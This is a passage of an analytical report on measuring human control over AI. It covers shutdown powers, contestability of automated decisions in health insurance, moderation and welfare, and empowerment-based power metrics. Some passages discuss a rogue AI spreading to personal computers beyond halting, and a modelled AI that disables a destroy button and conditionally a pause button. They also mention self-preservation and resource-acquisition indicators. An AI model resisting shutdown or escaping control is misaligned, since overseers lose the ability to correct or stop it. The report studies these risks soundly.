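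National powers vary widely. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless the company has good cause to refuse. This power is unusually broad on paper, but the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, and Perez doubts that so many agencies could handle a real emergency without a dedicated organisation behind them. Vietnam's agencies can require a company to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and Chinese regulators can order companies to suspend AI services.

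The United States has no AI-specific law that allows the government to halt a running system. The government used an export control order against Fable 5, and the order's exact legal basis remains unpublished. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but it has not become law.

| Actor | Power to stop | Power to inspect or warn | Legal or published basis |
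|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Can halt a hosted model everywhere | Full access to the model | Control of the model; safety frameworks that cover delays |
| Cloud companies | Can shut down the servers they operate | Depends on their access | Control of the servers |
| Chip suppliers | Can withhold new chips | Little once they have sold the chips | Control of supply; export controls on sales |
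| European Commission | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Can request documents and evaluate models | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 |
| EU national authorities | Can order companies to withdraw or recall systems | Can evaluate systems that may present a risk | AI Act, Articles 79 to 83 |
| US federal government | No AI-specific power; has used export controls | Up to 30 days' early access if the developer agrees | Order of 12 June 2026; Executive Order 14,409 |
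| California and New York | None over a frontier model because of a safety incident | Developers must report critical safety incidents | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 |
| Outside evaluators | None | Can test, warn and sometimes publish | Agreements with developers |

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access employees have, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had described who outside the company could stop it from doing something. They propose contracts that give evaluators the power to stop a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a test environment.

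Coleman's indices can show that extra actors add little. Suppose a model runs on three cloud companies' servers and stops everywhere if either the developer halts it or all three companies shut it down. Of the 16 combinations of these four actors, nine can stop the model: the eight that include the developer and the one with only the three cloud companies. The power to act is the share of combinations that work, so it is 9/16, compared with 1/2 if the developer were the only actor. The power to initiate a halt is the share of the seven failing combinations that an actor would make work by joining. It is 1 for the developer and only 1/7 for each cloud company. A regulator whose orders go through the developer doesn't provide another way to stop the model if the developer can't or won't obey.

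Stopping a model that runs on many people's own machines can be harder still. According to the 2025 paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, authorities trying to shut down a rogue AI system in an emergency would first have to find the hardware it was running on, perhaps by tracing its internet address. Shutting it down would be fairly straightforward if it were confined to data centres but much harder if it had spread to personal computers. Thousands of people might then each be able to stop one copy, with nobody able to stop them all.

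Past incidents show who has stopped AI systems. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reports from the public AI Incident Database and resolved many of their disagreements himself. He kept 1,213 incidents in which AI was central to the harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In the other 241, companies or other private organisations decided to stop it in 76, government agencies in 58 and courts in 41. Infrastructure providers cut off the system in 34, and a built-in technical stop worked in 32.

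In 506 of the 972 incidents where the system wasn't stopped, Perez judged that the technology to stop it existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. Giving more actors that authority might have helped. In another 340, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't, so adding actors would have helped only if the new ones had been more willing to act. Among autonomous systems, the technology was missing in 30 cases and the legal authority in only 5, which suggests that wider authority would help less with the AI agents that now cause the most concern.

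These figures are rough. The database contains only reported incidents and probably misses many harms that people quietly prevented. Perez also counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, although the technology to screen them reliably arguably doesn't exist.

### A dictator with a perfect off switch

Suppose one person rules a country and can halt any AI system in it instantly, at no cost. Nobody else can halt one or make the ruler do so. By Leech's calculation, a dictator's powers to initiate and prevent action are both 1, and the power to act is 1/2. The five bodies deciding by majority also have a power to act of 1/2, so that index alone can't distinguish them from a dictatorship. The individual indices show the difference, because everyone except the dictator scores zero, while each of the five bodies scores 6/16.

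The two arrangements also differ in how easily someone could corrupt them. To prevent a necessary halt or cause an unnecessary one, an attacker would have to bribe, threaten or deceive just one person if a dictator decides, but three of the five bodies if they decide by majority. If any one of the five could halt the system, the attacker would need all five to prevent a halt but only one to trigger it.

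A dictator's power to shut down AI could arguably count as collective control, since the ruler is a member of the society and could stop a dangerous machine sooner than five bodies that had to agree. People might be safer under the dictator in a sudden accident that threatened the ruler as much as everyone else. But if the ruler used AI to spy on opponents or refuse them benefits, a perfect off switch that only the ruler could use would not protect them.

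The ruler therefore controls AI, and the society controls it only to the extent that it controls the ruler. If a halt is equally likely whether or not the public demands one, then in Dahl's terms the public has no power over that decision, and the off switch is a measure of the ruler's control alone.

An elected leader with the same switch is a less extreme case. Suppose parliament needs 30 days to replace a leader who refuses to halt a harmful system. If the harm becomes irreversible after 90 days, the society still has 60 days after replacing the leader to halt the system. If it becomes irreversible after 72 hours, only the leader can halt the system in time.

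## What share of decisions can still be contested

Someone whom an AI system has wrongly refused a pension rarely needs anyone to halt the system. They need their own refusal changed, and an off switch doesn't do that, however many people can press it. The contestable share measures how often such a change is within reach:

contestable share = decisions that an affected party has a real chance of changing / all AI-made or AI-shaped decisions

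Anyone who wants to calculate it has to settle what counts as one decision and how much each decision matters.

### Counting and weighting decisions

The share of decisions that can still be contested can vary greatly with how an auditor counts the total. If an AI system pays a million pensions every month, the auditor could count 12 million payments a year, a million entitlements or a single formula. Totals also differ under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to record each restriction of a user's content or account in a public database and to publish totals in their own reports. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the two sources for the second half of 2025. For actions that LinkedIn took on its own initiative under its terms of use, the database held 0.15 million records,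 while LinkedIn's report gave 4.01 million, about 27 times as many. For YouTube, excluding advertisements, the report gave about 176 times as many as the database.

An organisation can also change the figure by having people request more decisions. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. They often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%. Elevance therefore looks three times as lenient, but it received three requests per member and UnitedHealth received one, so each denied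 about 0.13 requests per member. A company could raise its contestable share in the same way, by adding thousands of trivial decisions that anyone can overturn.

Weighting decisions by their stakes makes the contestable share harder to measure. Suppose a bank's AI system makes 990 decisions about $10 fees, which customers can contest, and 10 decisions about $100,000 loans, which they can't. The contestable share is 99% by number but only about 1% by value. Money is an imperfect weight, though, because losing $500 can matter more to a poor customer than losing $5,000 does to a rich one. Publishing separate shares for minor and serious decisions is probably safer than combining them into one figure that hides disputed weights.

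### From a right to a correction

A person has a formal right to challenge a decision if some rule lets them. To have an effective one, they must also find out about the decision, be able to bear the effort of challenging it, and reach someone who is able and sometimes willing to change it. For a wrong decision, the chance of correction is a product:

chance of correction = chance that someone notices × chance that they then challenge it × chance that the challenge succeeds

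Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Half of them realise that something is wrong, 12% of those 500 appeal, and 80% of the 60 appeals succeed. Only 48 of the wrong decisions, or 4.8%, are corrected, although all 1,000 people had the right to appeal. If every appeal succeeded, the figure would rise only to 6%. If everyone noticed the error, it would reach 9.6%. If the office automatically reviewed every refusal, and the reviewers were as good as those who hear appeals, it would reach 80%.

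The chain measures how often decisions are corrected, not how often people could have had them corrected. Someone who ignores a wrongly rejected $5 claim because an appeal isn't worth ten minutes still had a real chance of changing the decision, unlike someone who would need a lawyer they can't afford. Both cases lower the appeal rate, so an auditor also has to ask people why they didn't appeal.

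### Health insurance denials

Medicare Advantage has some of the best figures on how often denials are appealed and reversed. In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorization requests in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials and won at least a partial reversal in 80.7% of those appeals. Appeals therefore reversed about 9% of all denials at least in part, or roughly 380,000.

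AI and people both shape these decisions, but nobody has published how much each contributes. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a survey of 93 US health insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning for a broad range of tasks, including prior authorization. Under federal rules, a health care professional must review any Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity, and insurers may not rely on software that ignores the patient's circumstances. Patients have sued over the use of particular algorithms, and those cases are still in the courts. Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarises a 2023 class action in which the plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealthcare wrongly denied care to elderly patients by overriding their doctors.

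The published rates don't show what share of wrong denials were corrected on appeal. Suppose that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. Appeals then corrected 100% of the wrong denials if all the unappealed denials were right, about 21% if unappealed denials were wrong half as often as appealed ones, and about 9.5% if all the unappealed denials were wrong. Narrowing this range would require reviewing a random sample of the unappealed denials.

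The results also vary with the type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports rates for three kinds of care after a hospital stay, along with the typical cost to Medicare of a stay in each. The last column is the share of denials that people appealed multiplied by the share of appeals that succeeded.

| Type of care | Average cost of a stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Denials reversed |
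|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| All services, 2024 | – | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |

Patients appealed the most expensive denials twice as often as the nursing facility denials but won far less often. The 80.7% success rate for all services is therefore a poor estimate of how often appeals succeed when the most money is at stake. Even a successful appeal may come late for someone just out of hospital, since an initial denial delayed care by five or six days on average.

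An appeal can succeed even if the first decision was sound, because the first request may have lacked a document. Insurers also have a reason to reverse their own denials. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds one, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there can hurt the plan's public quality rating. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the US health department's inspector general, still concludes roughly that the high success rate of appeals over nursing facilities shows the first decisions were bad. It raises particular concern about naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled half of the requests, because insurers reversed 97% of its denials when patients appealed.

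The newest data are consistent with that explanation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage. They reversed 47% in Medicaid managed care, which mainly covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither Medicaid managed care nor the marketplace plans have automatic independent review. The 67% isn't strictly comparable with the 80.7% for 2024, because it covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests. The new rules don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can use the published figures to calculate what share of denials were appealed or what share were eventually reversed.

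### Content moderation in the EU

The Digital Services Act tries to make each step of contesting a decision easier. According to the European Commission, platforms must tell users why they removed content or restricted an account, which helps users notice the decision. Users can then complain to the platform free of charge and, if that fails, go to an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems by February 2026, and platforms had reversed 30% of them.

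Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tallies more recent figures, which the platforms themselves reported for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

TikTok ruled on 15.4 million complaints and reversed its original decision in 46.2% of them. The complaints equal about 6% of the actions in TikTok's own report, or 9% of its records in the EU database, so TikTok reversed roughly 3% or 4% of its decisions after a complaint. This share is approximate because some of the complaints will have concerned decisions from before July.

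In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, treat successful appeals as a minimum number of wrongful removals rather than an estimate of the total. Suppose a platform promises in advance that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals on the original evidence. It has conceded an error rate of at least 4.7%, however unrepresentative the people who appealed. This would fail to show that the platform missed its target only if more than 36.2% of the reversals were not admissions of error but, for example, goodwill gestures. A low count doesn't show that the platform met its target, since users may not have appealed. The argument is theoretical, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance, so at present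 there may be nothing to compare the count with.

Very few users take their disputes to an independent body. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes submitted to these bodies in those six months, against 45.3 million complaints with known outcomes. Platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that a dispute body can rule for the user by default when a platform doesn't send the content, which may account for some of these losses.

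Platforms can also discourage complaints. They imposed 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", over 90% of them at YouTube. These suspensions may be a sensible defence against spam, or they may deter people with good cases. The problem could grow as AI tools that write appeals make complaining almost effortless.

It is also hard to tell which of these decisions AI made. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok labelled 91% of its records as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its records as manual, which the researchers consider implausible because X dealt with practically all the content on the day users posted it. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in one place and no fully automated decisions in another.

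### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran on a large scale from 2016, used simple automation rather than AI. It took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared it with the benefits they had received. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months when they were entitled to benefits. The scheme then sent them a debt notice, and they had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

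Some people who appealed won, but each successful appeal corrected one debt and left the formula unchanged. From March 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard these appeals ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal against these rulings, and because the tribunal didn't publish them, other people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn of them. The government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, about 32 months after the first ruling. That month it also conceded a test case in the Federal Court, and in 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million.

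In the Netherlands, officials decided childcare benefit cases, and from 2013 a self-learning model helped select which claims they checked. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded a full year's benefits back over small mistakes. Demands for tens of thousands of euros were hard to miss, and many of these parents went to court. They usually lost, because the highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and compensation took years more.

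An auditor who looked only at formal rights would have given both countries a high score throughout. In the Dutch case the main problem was the low chance of success, which more advice centres or clearer letters would have done little to raise. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar danger in moderation. If the automated system, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misapply the rules in the same way, appeals will fail, and the low number of reversals will make the system look accurate.

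### Human review in EU law and in practice

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions about individuals that software, including AI, makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may make such decisions if a contract requires it or the person consents, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. National laws can authorise other cases, with suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a company can't always avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article.

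Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk AI systems. It entitles the person affected to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, but not to a new decision. It would therefore mostly help people notice errors. The right was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of the Act's duties for these systems until at least December 2027, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before then.

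A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer agrees with whatever the software recommends. In Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get, clerks changed fewer than one in 100 of its results in the scheme's early years. This figure is ambiguous on its own, because clerks should rarely overrule software that is rarely wrong, so the useful measure is the share of wrong results that reviewers overrule.

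In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%, so even they accepted many wrong suggestions.

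In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments and did not find that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. They did find signs that people followed the algorithm's advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. If that holds in real offices, human review may fail most often for the groups that most need it. Having reviewers reach their own view before seeing the system's would probably help, but it takes longer and reduces the savings from automation.

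### Counting the decisions that change

Appeals come after a decision, and the affected person has to start them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want organisations to count changes made earlier, when somebody inside challenges a decision before it takes effect. For each important decision, the organisation would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The objector's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through. Banks, hospitals and insurers would keep these records, as would AI companies. The public would get a summary, and an outside supervisor would see the full records.

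If staff add an objection to the file only after the decision, the record shows that somebody disagreed but not that the objection could have changed the decision.

Suppose an insurer's AI system proposes 10,000 denials, and staff challenge 400 and change 250. Those 250 patients get their care without having to notice an error or write a letter, the weakest steps in contesting a denial. If staff change only 50 the next year, the system may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking. The insurer could find out by adding 100 denials it knows are wrong and counting how many the staff catch. The number of changed denials is also easy to inflate, for example by having the system propose absurd denials for staff to reject.

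The count covers challenges made by employees, so it doesn't replace the contestable share. A claimant whose case no employee took up still needs a way to object.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of where their society is going even if every decision could be contested. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to work, buy, create, pay taxes and fight. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and those that still do may lose out to competitors. Each change could be legal and sensible on its own. Even if no AI system rebelled, people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in words that Chin and colleagues quote.

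Suppose that each year an AI system advises a ministry to save money by lowering the income limit for benefits by 2%, and officials always accept the advice. After 20 years the limit is a third lower. Throughout, every claimant can appeal, and the office corrects every case in which it has misapplied the rule. But an appeal can establish only that a claimant's income was below the limit, not that the limit should have stayed the same.

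Voters who dislike the limit can elect a government that raises it, and if they don't, perhaps they agree with it. That is a reasonable reply as long as voting still changes policy. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it always will, since a state that draws its revenue from AI companies rather than from workers has less to fear from ignoring its citizens. This is a forecast about incentives, and nobody has yet shown that AI has weakened voters' influence in this way. The contestable share couldn't reveal such a change, because it is calculated from decisions considered separately.

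An aggregate measure would have to record whether challenges ever lead to changes in the rule behind a decision. One simple version is the share of people affected by an error who get a correction after a successful appeal exposes it. If 50 claimants win appeals over a fault that affected 10,000, and the office corrects only those 50 cases, the share is 0.5%. If it corrects all 10,000, the share is 100%. Robodebt would have scored close to zero on this measure for more than two years while individual appeals were succeeding.

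That still covers only errors, and the falling income limit wasn't an error. Dahl's measure of power is better suited to the direction of policy. It would compare the chance that a policy changes when most people want it to with the chance that it changes when they don't. Gilens and Page tried this, without considering AI, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States and concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence once the wishes of the rich and of organised groups were accounted for. Other researchers dispute this, partly because rich and average citizens usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Repeating such a study every few years might show whether public influence falls as governments use more AI, though it would be slow, and other causes could explain a decline.

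More recently proposed indicators measure other things. Chin and colleagues mention a set of seven by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (2026), including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. All of these describe how an AI system behaves, and gradual disempowerment could happen with systems that do none of them. Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at users instead, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. They found a severe risk in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but the risk had grown over time, and users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. People who are pleased with advice that is displacing their judgment are unlikely to contest it, so the process of contesting a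 decision would fail at its first step.

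## Measuring control by the futures people can still reach

Latency, cost, breadth and contestability all describe what people can do about an AI system or its decisions. All four can score well while the range of outcomes open to people narrows. When the income limit for benefits fell by 2% a year, every claimant could still appeal, but each year fewer people could get support if they needed it. Measuring the range of outcomes people can bring about instead would show that loss without anyone having to find a faulty system. This approach measures how many different conditions people can reach, whereas recoverable states concern the way back to one particular condition.

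### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind in 2005 and called it empowerment. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that someone could send through their actions alone to an observer who sees only what the world looks like afterwards. One bit is enough to answer a yes or no question. A clerk with one button that approves a claim and another that refuses it has one bit of empowerment over the claim. If both buttons approve it, the clerk has none.

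In symbols:

empowerment = the largest value of I(A; S′) for any way of choosing actions, where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the action, S′ is the later state of the world, and H measures uncertainty in bits. H(S′) is how much the outcome varies, and H(S′ | A) is the variation that remains once the observer knows the action, which is due to chance. If each of the clerk's buttons does the opposite of its label 11% of the time, H(S′) is 1 and H(S′ | A) is about 0.5, so the clerk has about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits of control.

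*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) points out that empowerment measures the influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent uses it. A clerk who could refuse claims but has approved every one for years has as much empowerment as a clerk who refuses half of them. The measure therefore fits the idea of control as an ability.

The weakness of empowerment is that it doesn't account for what people want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways an AI assistant could set up a person's surroundings. In the first, the person has three turns and can flip one of seven switches on each turn or do nothing. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits, but the switches have no effect on any of the person's four possible goals. In the second,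 the switches don't work, but the person can attain whichever goal they choose on any of the three turns, or none. That makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the first setup.

The paper discloses that Claude did the derivations and drafted the text under an author's direction, but this example is simple enough to check by hand.

### The chance of attaining each goal

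Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put goals into the measure. They designed it as something for an AI system to increase, though an auditor could also use it to keep score. It has four steps for each person:

1. List the goals the person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which a claimant's pension is correct. Nobody has to find out which goal the person really has.
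2. Predict how the person would pursue each goal, given their habits, what they expect of others and their limited ability to pick the best action. The model also has them assume that the AI system might do the worst thing it has not committed itself to avoiding.
3. Estimate the chance, V, that they would attain each goal, given how the AI system and other people are actually likely to behave.
4. Combine the chances: power = log₂ of the sum of V^ζ over all the goals.

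The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2.

If a person can attain any of eight goals for certain, the sum is 8 and their power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If they lose four of the goals, their power falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. When every goal is certain to be attained if chosen, losing half of them always reduces power by one bit. If the person keeps all eight goals but would attain each only half the time, the sum is 8 × (½)² = 2 and their power is 1 bit, so in this case unreliability reduces power more than losing half the goals does.

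To combine people's power into one measure, the paper adds up 2^(−ξ × power) for everyone and treats a smaller total as better. With ξ = 1, a person with no power adds 1 to the total, a person with one bit adds ½, and a person with ten bits adds about 0.001, so further gains for the powerful hardly change the total. If someone loses their last choice between two outcomes, the total rises by ½, and no gain to one other person who already has at least one bit can offset that.

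This protection is weaker than it sounds. Suppose three people have one bit each, for a total of 1.5. If one drops to zero and the other two rise to three bits each, the total falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. A result in the 2026 follow-up implies that ξ must be about 20 to protect one person's last choice against gains to a million others in the same position. At that value, the score depends almost entirely on the least powerful people.

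### The axioms

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive similar formulas from axioms, conditions they think any good measure should meet. The first requires the list of goals to cover every state, which excludes lists that treat some situations as ones nobody could want. The next six concern the score for a single goal.

| Condition | What it excludes |
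|---|---|
| Only the probabilities of what happens matter | Credit for a right that never changes an outcome |
| The score is zero only if the goal is unreachable, and always zero then | Credit for impossible goals, or none for unlikely ones |
| An attained goal scores 1 and any other scores less | Treating a pension promised for next year as equal to one already paid |
| The score depends only on the possible scores at the next step | Judging the same prospects differently because of how they arose |
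| It rises smoothly as those later scores rise | Thresholds below which improvements count for nothing |
| A possible outcome that two situations share doesn't affect which is better | Reversing a ranking because of something that is the same in both |

These conditions allow several formulas, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest, which is the probability of attaining the goal with a small deduction for delay. Seven more conditions govern how to combine the goals into a measure of one person's power.

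| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which goals are attainable, only how attainable they are | Giving medicine more weight than wallpaper |
| Power rises smoothly with the score for every goal | Counting only a person's best option |
| A goal with the same score in two situations doesn't affect which is better | Extra credit for options that are unlike the others |
| Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | Averages, which fall as the list grows |
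| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Treating a choice between gambles as equal to a choice between certainties |
| Delaying every goal equally doesn't change a ranking | Rankings that reverse when everything takes longer |
| Power over two separate areas of life adds up | Raw counts, which multiply: 8 options in one area and 4 in another make 32 combinations, or 3 + 2 = 5 bits |

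Together these lead to the logarithm of a sum of powers, as in the 2025 paper. The last group concerns the combination of people.

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Only individuals' power counts | Power that only groups have |
| It doesn't matter who has the power | Favouring officials or the AI system's owner |
| The total rises smoothly with each person's power | Ignoring anyone |
| People with the same power in two situations don't affect which is better | Judging people's power relative to the average |
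| Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing | A better score for having a dictator |
| Delaying everyone's goals equally doesn't change a ranking | Rankings that reverse when everything takes longer |
| Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, as long as the stronger one stays at least as strong | Simply adding up everyone's bits |
| Some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to an equal | Unlimited sacrifice of one person for another |
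| If there is only one person, power over separate areas adds up | A different scale for societies and individuals |

The resulting total is −log₂ of the sum from the 2025 paper. Each extra person with limited power lowers this total, so an auditor comparing countries would have to correct for population. With ξ = 1, a country of 1,000 people with 3 bits each scores about −7, and a country of 10 million such people scores about −20. The 2026 paper adds conditions for combining scores over time and under uncertainty, and chooses formulas that favour steady and predictable power.

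### What the researchers tested

The only experiment in the two papers took place in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells. One simulated human stood behind a locked door, and every open cell was a possible goal. In all five training runs, an AI system trained to increase the human's power learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing which cell the human wanted to reach. This shows that the measure can guide useful behaviour in a very simple case, where opening a door clearly increases the number of cells the human can reach.

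The rest is analysis of small models. In one of them, having more options can reduce a person's power. Suppose someone has a 74% chance of getting the option they intend from a menu of eight, and their accuracy falls as the menu grows. By the 2026 formulas, their power is about 2.1 bits with eight options, 2.4 with 19 and 1.5 with 100. Standard empowerment would keep rising with the number of options.

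In another model, an AI system that tries to increase human power will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people could never use its help again. It will usually leave a pause button working unless it expects people to press it too often. In one simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without. The system kept the pause button working only if the chance of someone pressing it at each step was below about one in 11. A society could therefore lose the ability to halt the AI system while its score for reachable futures rose, so this measure can't replace the ones based on intervention.

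### Which options count

Collingridge advised people to keep their options open. Croy objected that every decision closes some options and opens others, and that the number left is "always practically infinite". He thought it made sense to maximise only desirable options, which requires some ability to predict what people will want.

Economists and philosophers who study freedom of choice have the same difficulty. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that counting the options is the only way to rank sets of options by freedom that meets three plausible conditions. The conditions are that any two sets with a single option give equal freedom, that two options give more freedom than one, and that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which gives more. By this rule, a red bus and a blue bus give a commuter as much freedom as a bus and a train. In *A Measure of Freedom*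 (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter suggested dividing space and time into units and measuring the physical extent of the actions open to someone, so that the result wouldn't depend on how people describe the options. But a large physical movement may matter much less than signing a document.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort their measure. They suggest treating every state in the AI system's model of the world as a goal, but someone still has to decide how finely the model divides the world.

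A better reply is to fix one list of goals before a deployment and use it for every later measurement. If the list splits every goal into two equally attainable versions, measured power rises by one bit on both dates and the change between them stays the same. Splitting goals unevenly is more dangerous because it can hide a loss. Suppose a person is certain to achieve eight goals and then loses four of them, but the list divides one of the surviving four into 100 versions. The number of goals then falls from 107 to 103, and the measured loss shrinks from one bit to about 0.05. The organisation whose system is being assessed should therefore not write the list.

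Even with a fixed list, trivial options can outweigh a vital one. Suppose a claimant can choose whether a person or an AI system decides their case, which counts as one bit. The benefits office then removes that choice and instead lets claimants pick one of 16 colours for the website. The claimant's measured power rises from one bit to four, because the measure doesn't account for which goals are attainable.

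Carter would reply that people can't know in advance which freedoms they will value, so even options that look trivial may be worth having. That is a good reason not to discard options hastily, but it hardly justifies the trade in this example. Weighting the goals would be more effective. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI system could replace the plain sum with one weighted by how likely people are to have each goal. If colours had no weight, the claimant's power would fall from one bit to zero. But weighting drops the condition that all goals count equally, and it requires knowledge of people's wishes, which the approach was meant to do without.

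### What people can do only together

Suppose five people decide by majority whether to halt an AI system. If the others are equally likely to vote either way, each person gets the result they vote for with probability 11/16. By the 2025 formula with ζ = 2, each scores log₂(2 × (11/16)²), or about −0.08 bits. Now suppose the government abolishes the vote and keeps the system running permanently. Each person can "attain" one of the two outcomes with certainty and the other never, so each scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Everyone's score has risen slightly, although together the five have lost the power to choose.

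In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention the remedy of also measuring the power of groups to attain collective goals. As a group, the five voters would fall from one bit to zero. But five people can form 31 groups, and 30 people can form more than a billion, so an auditor would have to select groups that can really act together, such as a parliament, a court or a union. The auditor would also have to know the rules by which these groups decide, as with Coleman's indices.

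Empowerment has a similar problem. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the formula for a single agent doesn't extend directly to several that interact. Increasing one person's empowerment can also reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated AI assistants to increase one user's empowerment and measured the effect on a bystander. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the gridworlds, depending on the conditions. In an office, a manager's AI assistant might disempower colleagues by repeatedly booking the only meeting room.

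### From a gridworld to a society

Latency and cost also miss the bystander's loss in the meeting room. The assistant is working as its user intended, so there is no incident from which to time a response, and perhaps nobody would think of halting it. A measure of reachable outcomes can record the loss. Yang and colleagues also distinguish between whether an outcome is possible and whether a person's own actions affect it, which matters for gradual disempowerment. If an AI system always grants good pensions but ignores what claimants ask for, a good pension is still reachable, but the claimants have no influence over it.

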